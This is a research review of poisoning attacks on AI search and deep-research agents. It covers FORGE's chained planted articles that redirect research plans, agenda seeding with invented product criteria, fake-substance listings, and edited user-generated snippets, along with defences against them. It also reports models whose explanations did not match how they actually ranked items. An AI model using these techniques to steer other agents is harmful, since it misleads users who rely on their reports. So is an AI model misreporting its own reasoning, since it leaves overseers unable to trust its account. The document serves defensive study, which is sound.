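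Experiments without poisoned sources also suggest that an agent's chance of recovery depends on what it reads next and what it has already written. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) tested models on passages containing the right answer, with or without the model's earlier wrong answer in the conversation. For one model, Nemotron, a confidently stated wrong answer lowered accuracy by 16.1 percentage points with the same passages.

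In separate tests with search, Pagadala and colleagues put a page with the answer at the top of the first results, but the agents often did not open it. Putting the decisive passage directly into the context worked much better, raising accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with an uninformative passage. An agent midway through a KidnapRAG chain is unlikely to find such a passage, because its queries are about someone who does not exist.

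Telling agents to be careful may not be enough once a planted page has misled them. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on shopping questions, using planted pages that praised invented brands but contained no commands. A cautionary prompt made the agents verify claims more often but rarely led them to abandon a brand they had already accepted.

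## Does the harm come from the changed plan or from the added false evidence?

A planted document can damage a research report by supplying false statements that the agent repeats. It can also change what the agent investigates, so that parts of the report answer a question the attacker chose. Both happen together in an ordinary attacked run, and counting the false statements in the finished report will not separate their effects. Pan and colleagues, who devised the FORGE attack, tried to separate them by taking the research plan from one attacked run and using it in another.

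### How planted documents get into the plan

In FORGE, the attacker plants up to five articles and gives the agent no commands. Each article argues for one step of a larger case and builds on the others, so an agent that finds several of them seems to have found independent sources that agree. Only the last article states the full conclusion the attacker wants in the report.

In the paper's example, the user asks about the current status of commercial nuclear fusion. The attacker wants the report to conclude that mainstream magnetic fusion has failed and that sonofusion is becoming dominant. Sonofusion is a proposed method that uses sound waves to collapse bubbles in a liquid.

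The agent in the main experiments was gpt-researcher, an open-source deep research agent that runs a search before it plans. Let $D_0$ be the documents from that first search and $L_s$ the model that plans. For a root query $q$, the list of subtasks is then

$$T = L_s(q, D_0).$$

If planted articles rank high in $D_0$, the planner may treat their subject as part of the topic and write a subtask $\hat{t}$ that fits the attacker's narrative $V$. In the fusion case, one such subtask was to explore sonofusion.

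The agent then searches separately for each subtask and ranks documents by how well they match that subtask, not the root query. As with the invented person in KidnapRAG, the planted articles face far less competition from genuine pages when the search is about sonofusion than when it is about commercial fusion. The altered subtask therefore tends to bring back more of the attacker's articles, $D_{\hat{t}}$, and a second model, $L_m$, turns them into a sub-report:

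$$\hat{s} = L_m(\hat{t}, D_{\hat{t}}).$$

The final report combines all the sub-reports, so one altered subtask can put the attacker's claims into it even if every other subtask is clean. The attack spread much further in the fusion run, where planted material made up 85.8% of what the agent retrieved and 77.4% of its subtasks fitted the attacker's narrative.

An altered subtask can also shape later rounds of planning. According to GPT Researcher's *Introducing Deep Research* (2025), the agent builds the query for the next level from the previous research goal and a set of follow-up questions. That query doesn't include the user's words unless the goal happens to repeat them, so once a goal is about sonofusion, planning at the next level starts from that topic.

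### PRISM, a measure of how much of the report changed

Pan and colleagues score reports with a measure called PRISM, the weighted share of a report's claims that match the planted narrative. A language model extracts 30 claims from the report and ten from each planted article. It sorts the report's claims into five types and judges whether each one matches any planted claim. The types have different weights:

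| Type of claim | Weight | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 4 | Asserts something specific that a reader could check |
| Prescriptive | 5 | Recommends an action or policy |
| Evaluative | 6 | Judges one thing against another |
| Causal | 7 | Explains an effect by its cause |
| Framing | 8 | Tells the reader how to view the whole topic |

If $w(c)$ is the weight of claim $c$, and $m(c)$ is 1 when the claim matches a planted one and 0 otherwise, then

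$$\text{PRISM} = \frac{\sum_c m(c)\,w(c)}{\sum_c w(c)}.$$

A short report might contain ten claims: five factual, one prescriptive, one evaluative, two causal and one framing. Their weights add up to 53. If the framing claim and one causal claim match the planted narrative, PRISM is 15/53, or 28%. If two factual claims match instead, PRISM is 8/53, or 15%, although two of the ten claims match in both cases.

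The weights are a design choice. Earlier research gives some support for ranking causal claims high, since people often keep relying on them after a correction, but nobody has calibrated the scale against what readers of these reports come to believe. When Pan and colleagues tried five other weightings, including equal weights, the main trends stayed the same.

A matching claim may also be true, because the planted articles start from uncontroversial observations. The evaluator takes ten claims from each article, so a run with five planted articles has 50 claims to match, while a run with one has ten. This difference may explain some of the rise in PRISM as attackers plant more articles.

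The matching seems fairly reliable, since human annotators agreed with the evaluator on 94.7% of 300 claims. Seven evaluator models gave the same ten runs average scores between 23.8% and 28.2%, so a difference of two or three points between studies with different evaluators would mean little. The fusion report was an unusually bad case, with a score of 48.5%.

### Results of the ordinary attack

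The main test used 25 questions from five categories, with five planted articles for each. For every subtask, the researchers added the planted articles to genuine web search results, ranked them together and kept only as many documents as the search had originally returned. A planted article therefore had to displace a genuine page to reach the agent. This imitates competition for ranking but leaves out site reputation, freshness and spam filters, so the authors treat their scores as an upper bound for the open web. OpenAI's o4-mini did the planning and GPT-4.1 did the writing. Both models are from 2025.

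PRISM averaged 26.4% with five planted articles. The table compares this with runs that had only one planted article. Learnings are the short notes that gpt-researcher makes from its sources and later uses to write the report.

| | One planted article | Five planted articles |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents with planted content | 23.7% | 52.3% |
| Subquestions aligned with the attacker | 21.7% | 29.6% |
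| Learnings aligned with the attacker | 19.5% | 34.0% |
| PRISM | 12.6% | 26.4% |

The three rates listed above PRISM were near zero without planted articles. With only the first article in the series planted, more than a fifth of the subquestions were already aligned, even though that article only sets up the attacker's conclusion. Planting five articles raised that share by only about eight percentage points, though PRISM doubled.

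With five articles, PRISM averaged 35.1% on questions that asked for a forecast and 14.2% on questions that asked for a comparison of methods. Pan and colleagues suggest that forecasts offer fewer firm facts to rely on and that the structure of a comparison is harder to redirect.

PRISM also varied by agent. On a subset of ten questions, it was 38.5% for gpt-researcher, 15.9% for DeerFlow and 7.5% for Perplexica. Perplexica filters its search results more aggressively, and for some questions it let through few or no planted articles.

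On the same ten questions, the researchers also tested articles that contained arguments but did not build on one another. PRISM was 27.9%, down from 38.5% with linked articles. The share of factual claims that matched the narrative was just under 38% in both versions, but the share of interpretive claims that matched fell without the links, from 49.5% to 28.4% for framing claims and from 44.5% to 29.9% for causal claims.

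### Moving a plan from one run to another

All the rates in the table above rise between one planted article and five, so they don't show whether the report gets worse because each subtask has more false evidence or because the subtasks themselves are different. To find out, Pan and colleagues saved the subtask lists from runs with one planted article and from runs with five. They then had the agent carry out each list twice, once with one planted article in the search results and once with five. The table below gives the average PRISM over the 25 questions.

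| Plan taken from runs with | One article during research | Five articles during research |
|---|---|---|
| One planted article (weakly poisoned plan) | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Five planted articles (strongly poisoned plan) | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the weakly poisoned plan, adding four more planted articles did not change PRISM. Switching to the strongly poisoned plan raised PRISM by 8.7 points with still only one planted article to find, and making both changes raised it by 15.4 points. The new plan alone therefore accounts for 56% of the increase, and the remaining 6.7 points appear only when the agent has both the new plan and the extra articles.

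The paper's explanation is that searches under the weakly poisoned plan seldom concern the topics of the additional articles. For example, an article on the triumph of sonofusion is little use to an agent looking up the budget of a magnetic fusion project. This would also explain why the additional articles began to matter once the plan had changed.

The experiment compares a weakly poisoned plan with a strongly poisoned one when the same planted articles are available during research. Both plans came from attacked runs, so there is no clean plan for comparison. The results therefore don't show how much of the lowest score in the table, 14.1%, comes from the plan and how much from the planted articles. Testing a clean plan with five planted articles, and the strongly poisoned plan with none, would help separate the two effects.

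A plan can also contain false evidence. The planner that wrote the strongly poisoned list had access to all five articles, including the one with the attacker's conclusion. If one of its subtasks were to explain why sonofusion overtook magnetic fusion, the model writing the sub-report could repeat that false claim without retrieving any planted page. Something like this probably happened in the runs that scored 22.8%, because the only planted article they could retrieve was the introductory one. The 8.7 points may therefore reflect both false claims in the plan and the effect of investigating a different question.

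The table also repeats two conditions from the main test, since combining a plan from a one-article run with one article is the ordinary attack, and likewise for five. The scores should differ only by chance. They were 12.6% in the main test and 14.1% in the transplant for one article, and 26.4% and 29.5% for five. These gaps of 1.5 and 3.1 points are a reason to be cautious about the 6.7 points that needed both changes, but they cast less doubt on the finding that the plan matters.

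If that finding is right, a defence that only filters search results may act too late, because the first search has already shaped the plan. Pan and colleagues drew this conclusion and proposed Root Query Anchoring, which puts the user's question back into the planning prompts and roughly halved PRISM in their test on ten questions. The transplant covers only gpt-researcher, which writes a list of subtasks before it researches them. An agent that decides on one search at a time has no such list to transplant, and the relative harm from the changed plan and the false evidence could be different.

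### Why deeper research changed the form of the damage

Pan and colleagues planted three articles and varied the research from one to four levels. PRISM stayed between 13% and 16% and did not rise steadily with depth, even though each added round of planning is another chance to poison the plan.

The shape of the search tree is one possible reason. GPT Researcher's *Deep Research* gives the default settings as four parallel paths and two levels, and the agent's code halves the number of paths at each new level, to a minimum of two. Four subtasks at the first level therefore lead to eight at the second and sixteen at the third. If one of the first four is poisoned and everything beneath it stays poisoned, the poisoned share is a quarter at every level. The share would grow only if clean branches became poisoned faster than poisoned ones returned to the user's question. PRISM measures a share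 of the report, so it doesn't rise when a poisoned branch grows at the same rate as the others.

In shallow runs, the planted narrative appeared mainly as framing, but from the second level onward, more of it appeared as factual claims. On a question about industrial policy, the report from two levels of research called market neutrality "not only a myth but a strategic vulnerability", which a reader could recognize as an opinion. The report from four levels described government support as a mechanism with measured effects, including a 250% increase in patents per worker. On solar cells, the two-level report announced the collapse of perovskite technology, while the four-level report cited field tests in which perovskite modules lost over 40% of their efficiency in eight months. The attacker had made up these figures. The four-level solar report also still used framing, such as announcing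 a "paradigm shift".

Pan and colleagues think that repeated summarizing preserves the planted premises but dilutes the source's framing of them. That fits how gpt-researcher condenses what it has read into learnings at each level, since a number or a named mechanism survives in a short note more easily than a point of view. Its questions also get narrower at deeper levels, so they call for specifics. Pan and colleagues did not test either explanation separately.

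The change is unlikely to be a labelling error, because annotators who checked a sample from these runs agreed with 94% of the factual labels and 96% of the framing labels. They agreed with only 68% of the causal labels, so any trend in causal claims would be less certain. PRISM may have stayed steady despite an increase in the number of planted claims, because a factual claim counts half as much as a framing claim. This also depends on how the report's other claims changed.

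Factual claims are easier to check in principle, but a reader has to find the false one in a long report. Luo and colleagues point out that such reports contain dozens of citations, that readers are unlikely to check any particular one, and that the accurate citations make a false conclusion more credible.

The depth test also shows that scores carry over poorly from one experiment to another. In the code that Pan and colleagues released, the main test uses two levels of research, and PRISM averaged 23.6% in that test with three planted articles. The depth test also includes two levels with three articles, but none of its averages exceeded 16%. That gap of more than seven points is nearly as large as the 8.7 points attributed to the plan alone in the transplant. Scores within one experiment are safer to compare, but the transplant needs repeating before anyone relies on its exact proportions.

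### When false evidence is enough

False evidence can do serious damage without any change to the plan. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, documents that supported a false conclusion about the user's question. They ran each agent with three different models on 100 tasks and counted a report only if it endorsed the conclusion as its own. No report did so without the documents. The researchers then varied when the documents first appeared:

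| When the false documents appeared | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| In the first search | 40.5% |
| In later searches | 44.2% |
| After the last genuine search results | 85.5% |

In the last condition, the false documents arrived after the agent had finished searching, so they could not affect any query, yet they did about twice as much harm as in the middle condition. Documents that arrived earlier could redirect the research, but the agent could also go on to find genuine evidence against them. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the late documents were certain to be in the agent's results, while those in the middle condition had to match one of its searches. But in the study's standard runs, agents retrieved at least one false document in 72% to 98% of tasks, so failing to retrieve the documents probably explains only part of the difference.

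These results are compatible with the transplant if the two attacks depend on the plan to different degrees. Each document that Zhu and colleagues used contained a complete false answer to the user's question, so an agent would find it through searches it was going to run anyway. FORGE promotes a side issue, and most of its articles become relevant only after the agent starts asking about sonofusion.

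The same study suggests that the 14.1% could instead have stayed unchanged because additional false documents generally add little, whatever the plan. One false document led 54.7% of reports to adopt the false conclusion, and five led 58.3% to adopt it. But the extra articles in the transplant added 6.7 points under the strongly poisoned plan, which favours Pan and colleagues' explanation.

Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, checked whether false evidence influenced an agent's later queries. They changed one fact in a document the agent had retrieved and let the agent continue. Its final answer was wrong in about a third of 527 cases. The agent searched again in 301 cases, and the altered fact appeared in a later query in only 19 of those (6%).

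In one example, the agent had to identify East Timor as the country in question and then name its president. The researchers replaced the country's name with that of an unrelated person. The agent never searched for that person, but it didn't recover either, and it answered that the president's name was not provided.

The 6% probably understates how often false evidence affects queries. In about two thirds of the cases, the altered fact was the answer to the user's question, so an agent that had found it had little reason to search for it again. A query can also change without containing the altered words, and the researchers could not check for this in the saved records. Pothuru and colleagues did not rerun the agents from the same point with the fact left intact, so some of the wrong answers might have occurred anyway. Still, a normal search history does not rule out that a false document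 made the answer wrong.

A changed plan can also do harm without any false statement. As *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) argues, a report can faithfully summarize everything the agent read and still be one-sided, because the agent's searches never turned up evidence that pointed the other way. PRISM counts only claims that match the planted articles, so it would miss a fusion report that was accurate in every sentence but left out magnetic fusion because the agent had searched for other topics. The transplant may therefore understate the harm that a changed plan can do.

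## Can a source change the goal while every query stays on topic?

Agenda seeding, the attack by Luo and colleagues, changes the standard by which an agent judges a subject without changing the subject. One planted page introduces an invented criterion for comparing products, and others report that the attacker's product does best on it. An agent that looks up the criterion and gives it enough weight will recommend that product, even though all its searches were about the kind of product the user wanted. By contrast, an agent that investigates sonofusion when the user asked about commercial fusion has visibly changed the subject.

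The idea came from a gap in their survey. Twelve of the 34 studies they classified were about ways to promote something in AI-generated answers, but none involved trying to do so through the agent's planning.

### One run, round by round

In one run, the model Kimi-K3 had to recommend a portable power station, a large rechargeable battery that can run appliances. The researchers had invented five such products. Wattix Grid was the best and led on three of the four standard buying criteria. The attacker's product, Ampere Flow, was third best and led on none.

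In the first round, the agent's general queries returned two planted pages, a buying guide and a technical explainer, among the ordinary ones. The guide named the same best products as the ordinary reviews and never mentioned Ampere Flow. But it also described a fictitious "Transient Load Stability Index". It claimed that the index predicted long-term satisfaction better than spec sheets did and that most reviews overlooked it. The guide said that scores varied greatly between products, but not which product scored highest.

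After reading each batch of pages, the agent makes notes, lists what it still needs to know and writes two or three follow-up queries. In the second round it searched for the index by name and found the third planted page, a laboratory report in which Ampere Flow led by a wide margin. The agent's finished report ranked Ampere Flow first.

No planted page contained a command. Someone who checked the buying guide for hidden advertising would find that it favoured the right products. The agent's search for the index would also look sensible, since a careful buyer who had read the guide might well search for it too.

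### Why praise failed where a new criterion worked

Power stations were one of 20 product categories. Luo and colleagues invented five products in each category and fixed their scores on four criteria, so they knew which recommendation was right and no model could answer from memory. A language model wrote 18 ordinary pages per category to match the scores, including reviews, forum threads and news articles. One search index held all the pages and returned four results per query. A sparse version kept only six ordinary pages about the product in question, to imitate a subject that few people write about.

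The researchers compared agenda seeding with two other attacks. One used pages that praised the target as the best product overall, with statistics and expert quotations. The other used the same pages, with a sentence added to each telling AI assistants to make the target their top pick. Each attack planted three pages on three new sites, and the attacker never knew what the agent would search for. The planted pages made up 3 of the 21 pages about the product in the dense version and 3 of the 9 in the sparse version.

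Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran each category twice and Kimi-K3 ran it once, so each cell below covers 100 runs. These comparisons use 800 of the study's 3,520 runs, and the rest tested variants of the attack and defences against it.

| Attack | Dense: target is top pick | Dense: best product is top pick | Sparse: target is top pick | Sparse: best product is top pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
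| None | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Praise | 0% | 98% | 6% | 93% |
| Praise and a command | 5% | 94% | 1% | 98% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 80% | 28% | 64% |

The agents read the promotional pages in every run and cited them in at least 98% of runs, but they nearly always sided with the ordinary pages, which were more numerous. The commands also had little effect, but one sentence at the end of a page is a fairly weak form of prompt injection, so this is not much evidence about stronger forms.

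Agenda seeding improved the target's average rank in 75% of the 40 combinations of category and corpus, so its effect did not depend on a few susceptible categories. Praise improved the average rank in 28% of the combinations.

Some simple arithmetic, which is not from the study, shows why a new criterion is so useful to an attacker. Suppose the agent scores products by a weighted average. Let $L$ be the best product's lead over the target on the ordinary criteria, $M$ the target's lead on the invented one, and $w$ the share of the total weight that the agent gives to the invented criterion. The target wins when

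$$wM > (1-w)L, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad w > \frac{L}{L+M}.$$

On a ten-point scale with $L = 1$ and $M = 5$, the target wins once $w$ exceeds about 17%. If an agent added the new criterion to the four old ones and weighted all five equally, the new criterion would get 20%, enough for the target to win.

An attacker who praises the target is trying to reduce $L$, and many genuine pages contradict the praise. But no genuine page mentions the invented criterion, so the attacker can make $M$ as large as they like and only has to persuade the agent that $w$ should not be close to zero. KidnapRAG had the same advantage because it sent agents to look for an invented person.

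Invented terms have fooled AI systems outside the laboratory too. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* reports that in 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg made up a skin condition called bixonimania and uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server. According to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, several popular chatbots might later have suggested it to someone who complained of sore, itchy eyes after too much screen time. The case shows how few pages it can take to make an invented term seem real, though it involved neither a product ranking nor a research plan.

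### How much of the effect goes through the plan?

At least one follow-up query named the invented metric in 72% of runs on the dense corpus and 88% on the sparse one. Luo and colleagues count each of these runs as a planning hijack. Several of their other results suggest that the agent's searches for the metric only partly explain why the attack works.

The agents often found pages reporting the target's lead without a follow-up query. On the dense corpus, 40% of runs found one through the general queries of the first round, while 53% first reached one through a follow-up query. On the sparse corpus, 82% found one in the first round. Kimi-K3's power station run did too, since the explainer it read at the start reported that Ampere Flow led on the index. Its second-round search added a laboratory report to that claim.

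Agents could also use the metric without searching for it. Across both corpora, 97.5% of reports mentioned the metric, but agents named it in a query in only 80% of runs. So in at least 17.5% of runs, the metric got into the report without appearing in a follow-up query.

The researchers also took the attack apart, using Qwen and DeepSeek only, with 80 runs per condition:

| Version of the attack | Dense: target is top pick | Sparse: target is top pick |
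|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| No bait page (the buying guide) | 10.0% | 18.8% |
| One round of search, no follow-up queries | 6.2% | not tested |

After the bait page was removed, the target still won in 8 runs out of 80 on the dense corpus, down from 10, and in 15 on the sparse corpus, down from 22. Neither drop is statistically significant. If the page's main function were to send the agent after the metric, removing it should have weakened the attack much more. The page probably contributes something, though, because it significantly affected how often the best product lost first place on the sparse corpus.

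Limiting the agent to one round reduced the attack's successes from 10 runs to 5 and the share of reports that mentioned the metric from 95% to 65%. That looks more like an effect of planning. But these numbers are also small, and an agent with one round reads fewer pages, so it has fewer chances to find a planted one by any route. A filter that discarded some of the searches for the metric also left the target's success rate unchanged, which is hard to explain if those searches were essential.

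Luo and colleagues conclude that follow-up searches and the bait page amplify the attack, but that it depends mainly on getting the new criterion into the evidence. That seems right. The changed plan matters most when many genuine pages cover the subject, because the planted pages are then less likely to appear in the first round and the agent needs follow-up searches to find them. The changed plan mattered more in the FORGE transplant because the extra articles there concerned a side issue, whereas a page about how to test power stations matches a general query about power stations.

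### A model can report a metric without using it

Success varied greatly by model. On the sparse corpus, the target became the top pick in 47.5% of Qwen's runs, 30% of Kimi's and 7.5% of DeepSeek's. On the dense corpus, the figures were 22.5%, 30% and 2.5%. Kimi's percentages are each 6 of 20 runs, so its rank relative to Qwen is uncertain, but DeepSeek was clearly more resistant than either.

DeepSeek mentioned the planted pages' invented metric in every one of its reports, yet it placed the target first or second in only 7.5% of them, compared with 48.8% for Qwen and 35% for Kimi. In the inequality above, DeepSeek behaved as if $w$ were small. All three models resisted plain praise about equally well, so Luo and colleagues suggest that recognizing promotion and judging whether a criterion deserves any weight are separate abilities.

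This also makes the attack's success easy to overstate. The metric appeared in the searches of 80% of attacked runs and in nearly all the reports, but it put the target first in only 22%. A user who received one of DeepSeek's reports would read about a measurement that does not exist, but would usually still get the right recommendation.

The sandbox makes the attack easier in some respects. It contains only a few hundred pages and ranks them by the words they share with the query, without checking a site's reputation or age. A single language model wrote all the ordinary pages. Because the brands are fictitious, the models have no prior knowledge to check the planted pages against, as they might for a well-known manufacturer. The agent was simple, with three rounds of search, and the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning. A commercial system would read more pages, which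 could weaken the attack or give it more chances to work. Luo and colleagues present their results as proof that the attack is feasible and do not offer 16% or 28% as estimates for real products.

### Do agents look up things that don't exist?

Most of Luo and colleagues' agents searched for the metric, but they had just read on a page that it was important. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, tested a subtler way to trigger a search. In their attack, a seller truthfully states in a product description that the product does not contain a certain substance, which is invented. An agent that doesn't recognize the name may look it up and find planted pages that link it to serious harm. It may then favour the one product described as free of it.

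As in agenda seeding, the agent compares products by a criterion that the attacker made up. But the attacker doesn't need to argue that the criterion matters, because the agent already tries to protect the user from harm. The listing contains no false claim, no command and no criticism of competitors. Davidson and colleagues reviewed the rules of 15 platforms for products, jobs and holiday rentals and found none that forbade content designed to manipulate an AI agent.

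The tests covered eight closed models, a stronger and a weaker one from each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and used real listings for beauty products, supplements, jobs and rentals. For jobs and rentals, the invented item was a contract provision or regulation. In each trial, a model ranked seven listings, one of which carried the added statement. The main results use 250 trials for each model and type of listing.

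The researchers tested the two halves of the attack separately. They measured steering by supplying a scripted search and a planted result, whether or not the model would have searched on its own. They measured searching by recording which queries the models wrote when they could make one tool call. They therefore did not measure how often the full attack succeeded, from reading the listing to changing the ranking.

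Search rates differed between companies, and the stronger of each company's two models searched for the invented term more often. More reasoning effort also generally increased searching, though not always significantly. Both Claude models looked the term up consistently across all four kinds of listing. These rates may be too low, because a model that used its only call on something else might have searched for the term if given another. But the models were instructed to make a safe and well-informed decision and encouraged to take any steps they needed to be confident about the ingredients or conditions, which probably prompted some searches.

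The next table shows how often the altered listing ranked in the top two, averaged over all eight models, when it was in the middle of the list. Random ranking would give 29%.

| Type of listing | Added statement only | Added statement and planted search result |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 39% | 56% |
| Jobs | 40% | 50% |
| Rentals | 41% | 46% |
| Supplements | 23% | 35% |

The gap for rentals is within the margin of error, partly because some models read the statement backwards. The invented rental terms sounded like protections for tenants, so being exempt from one looked like a drawback.

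These averages combine models that the attack steered with models on which it failed or backfired. The planted result raised the listing's rank for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on most types of listing. GPT-5.4, its smaller version and the Grok models mostly ranked the listing at or below its normal position. The OpenAI models usually left the invented term out of their explanations, and when they did mention it, they often treated it as clumsy writing. When the search returned nothing, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to their normal rankings, so the planted text had caused the change.

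The models most inclined to check an unfamiliar term were also among those most influenced by what they found. Checking is still good practice, because an agent that never looked up an unknown ingredient would miss real hazards. All eight models came out between October 2025 and May 2026, and later versions may behave differently.

### Knowing that a term is fake isn't enough

When Davidson and colleagues asked the models directly whether the planted search result was genuine, seven of the eight called it fabricated in at least 98% of trials. But the models rarely mentioned possible manipulation while ranking listings. Claude Opus 4.8 did so most consistently, in 6% to 10% of its explanations after a search.

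Even explicit suspicion didn't always help. In one trial, Opus 4.8 wrote that the search result appeared fabricated, called it a typical manipulation attempt and said it would disregard it. The listing still ranked second, compared with fifth in the same list without the added statement. Rankings vary from run to run, so one trial is weak evidence, but about 30% of the explanations that mentioned the invented term didn't match what happened to the listing's rank. A model's explanation is thus a poor guide to how much weight it gave a criterion, and DeepSeek's reports showed the same mismatch in the opposite direction.

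An agent told to distrust any term it doesn't recognize could also reject real terms newer than its training data, such as the name of a new safety law. Davidson and colleagues tested whether models could separate the study's invented terms from real ones by scoring how real each name seemed. On a measure where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing, every model scored at least 0.98 for long-established ingredients and laws. For real ones that first became public after January 2026, the scores fell to between 0.56 and 0.71.

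An agent can also be too distrustful. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) studies attacks with a fixed goal, such as getting an agent to recommend a particular product. It also tracks "false rejection," in which a defensive agent dismisses the legitimate products in a category along with the planted one, which can also help an attacker. An agent that rejected every unfamiliar criterion would make a similar mistake whenever a new one mattered.

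### Is a changed criterion drift?

There is a good case that the goal hasn't changed. The user asked for the best power station, and the agent spent the whole run trying to find it. People use research agents partly to discover criteria they hadn't thought of. If the index were real and did predict satisfaction, searching for it would be excellent research. On this view, the agent has simply believed a falsehood, as it did when a page named the wrong manufacturer for Lost Gravity.

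But the two questions differ in how fully they define a correct answer. Where Lost Gravity was built doesn't depend on anything the agent reads, so the agent's mistake doesn't change what counts as a correct answer. With the other question, the agent has to decide what "best" means, and its definition becomes part of its goal. Once the index dominates the ranking, the agent is answering "Which power station scores highest on this index?", even though the wording at the top of its context hasn't changed.

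Davidson and colleagues' "blizyester" case, which uses an invented substance, lies somewhere in between. A user who wants a safe product would agree that harmful ingredients should count against it. The attacker leaves that standard unchanged and supplies a false claim that makes a product fail it. Agenda seeding also relies on a factual claim, that the index predicts satisfaction, but that claim only serves to change how much each feature counts.

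It seems most useful to treat a planted criterion as drift when it decides the answer and the user would reject it if they knew where it came from. A user who learned that the index appeared only on three new websites would presumably not want it to outweigh everything in the ordinary reviews. By this standard, Kimi-K3's power station run drifted. Most of DeepSeek's runs did not, because the recommendation still rested on the ordinary criteria, although those in which the agent searched for the metric count as planning hijacks. A run could also drift without a hijack, if the agent met the metric in the first round and let it decide the ranking without ever searching for it.

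Leaving the topic and changing the criterion therefore need separate definitions. Luo and colleagues propose formally defining a hijacked research direction, for example by how far an agent's subquestions shift from the root query. That measure would suit the sonofusion case but, as they acknowledge, would fit their own attack poorly, because a question about load stability is still about power stations.

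The same problem limits the written declarations of scope that Jaradeh and Auer recommend. Declaring that the research should cover only portable power stations would not have excluded the index. If the user had listed the features to compare, such as capacity, weight and price, the agent would at least have had a standard that a planted page could visibly contradict. But a user who already knows which features matter needs less help from the agent.

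## Is one poisoned source enough?

For one planted page to redirect an investigation, a search has to return the page, and the page then has to outweigh everything else the agent reads. If $M$ is the event that the agent receives the page and $S$ is the attack's success, then

$$P(S) = P(M)\,P(S \mid M),$$

because a page that never reaches the agent has no effect. Many researchers measure only $P(S \mid M)$, since they put the page into the search results themselves. An attack that succeeds in 90% of such tests would succeed in only 9% of real runs if searches returned the page one time in ten.

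Whether one poisoned source is enough also depends on what the attack changes. A page may put a false claim in the report without changing any of the agent's searches, and most of the evidence about single pages concerns effects on the report.

### Will the agent come across the page?

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) describe WARP, an attack that does not require the attacker to get a new page ranked, in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They first put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling an internet contract or choosing a place for brunch, to three open-source research agents: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where the public can add text, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. Some of these pages kept appearing however the user phrased the question. OmniThink retrieved the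 same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a set about comparing products.

An attacker who comments on such a page benefits from its existing search rank. To test this without misleading the public, the researchers wrote software that intercepted the search results. Whenever a search returned the chosen page naturally, the software edited the page's snippet, the short extract shown with a search result, adding about 13 words that promoted something invented. One addition praised a nonexistent Mexican restaurant near Austin, and the agent's report then recommended the restaurant.

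| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different pages retrieved per question, without an attack | 12.5 | 28.4 | 5.9 |
| Runs in which a search returned the altered page | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| Reports that cited the page | 61% | 55% | 34% |
| Reports that named the invented entity | 31% | 37% | 22% |
| Reports that named it, counting only runs that received the page | 51% | 49% | 38% |

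The paper's abstract says that 38% to 51% of reports cited the planted text, and Luo and colleagues repeat this in their survey. But in the detailed results, those figures are from the last row of the table. Across all runs, the invented name appeared in 22% to 37% of reports.

STORM retrieved the most pages and encountered the altered page most often. Reading widely gives a planted page more chances to appear, even though the added variety might seem to protect an agent. The effect is modest, since STORM retrieved nearly five times as many pages as OmniThink but encountered the altered one only about a third more often.

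The topic strongly affected both whether agents received an altered page and how often they repeated its claim. For questions about weight-loss supplements, no agent received an altered page in any run, because almost no publicly editable pages appeared repeatedly in the search results. In runs where the agent did receive the page, an invented roadside assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%.

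After a draft of the paper came out, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements reported that people were already attempting such attacks there. The researchers then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from posts in similar communities. These questions were more varied than the original set, so the altered text reached the agent in only 21.5% of runs, and 10% of the reports named the fake compound.

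Zhang and colleagues chose each target from a log of what the same agent had retrieved in unattacked runs. An attacker can keep such a log for an open-source agent but would have to guess for a commercial one. Thirteen words are also about half the length of a normal snippet, so they stand out more there than on a full page. When the agents received whole Reddit threads instead, with about 130 words planted at the end of up to three of them, the invented entity appeared in the report in 18% to 31% of runs. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote all the reports.

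Pages that the public can contribute to also rank high in other searches. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, collected search results for 225 products, mainly in Chinese. For 52% of the products, the top result came from a site that accepts public contributions, about twice the share at any lower rank. Such sites help answer questions about taste or experience, so an agent would lose useful information without them.

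Planted text is already on the live web. Luo and colleagues cite a large-scale measurement by Khodayari and colleagues (2026), who looked for indirect prompt injections in real web pages and found that most are invisible to human readers. Such a measurement covers only pages that contain commands. It can't show how many pages try to steer agents with false leads or invented criteria, because those pages look like ordinary articles and reviews.

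### Can one page outweigh the others?

One poisoned source is often enough when conditions favour the attacker. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a single false document led agents to adopt its conclusion in more than half of their reports. The researchers had written the document for that question, in the style of a research paper, and attributed it to a prestigious institution. In tests with up to three documents, papers persuaded the agents in 61% of reports, blog posts in 53%, news articles in 44% and social media posts in 37.5%. When the researchers attributed the papers to obscure institutions, the rate fell to 46%. A forum comment is easy to plant, but it would probably persuade fewer agents than these papers did.

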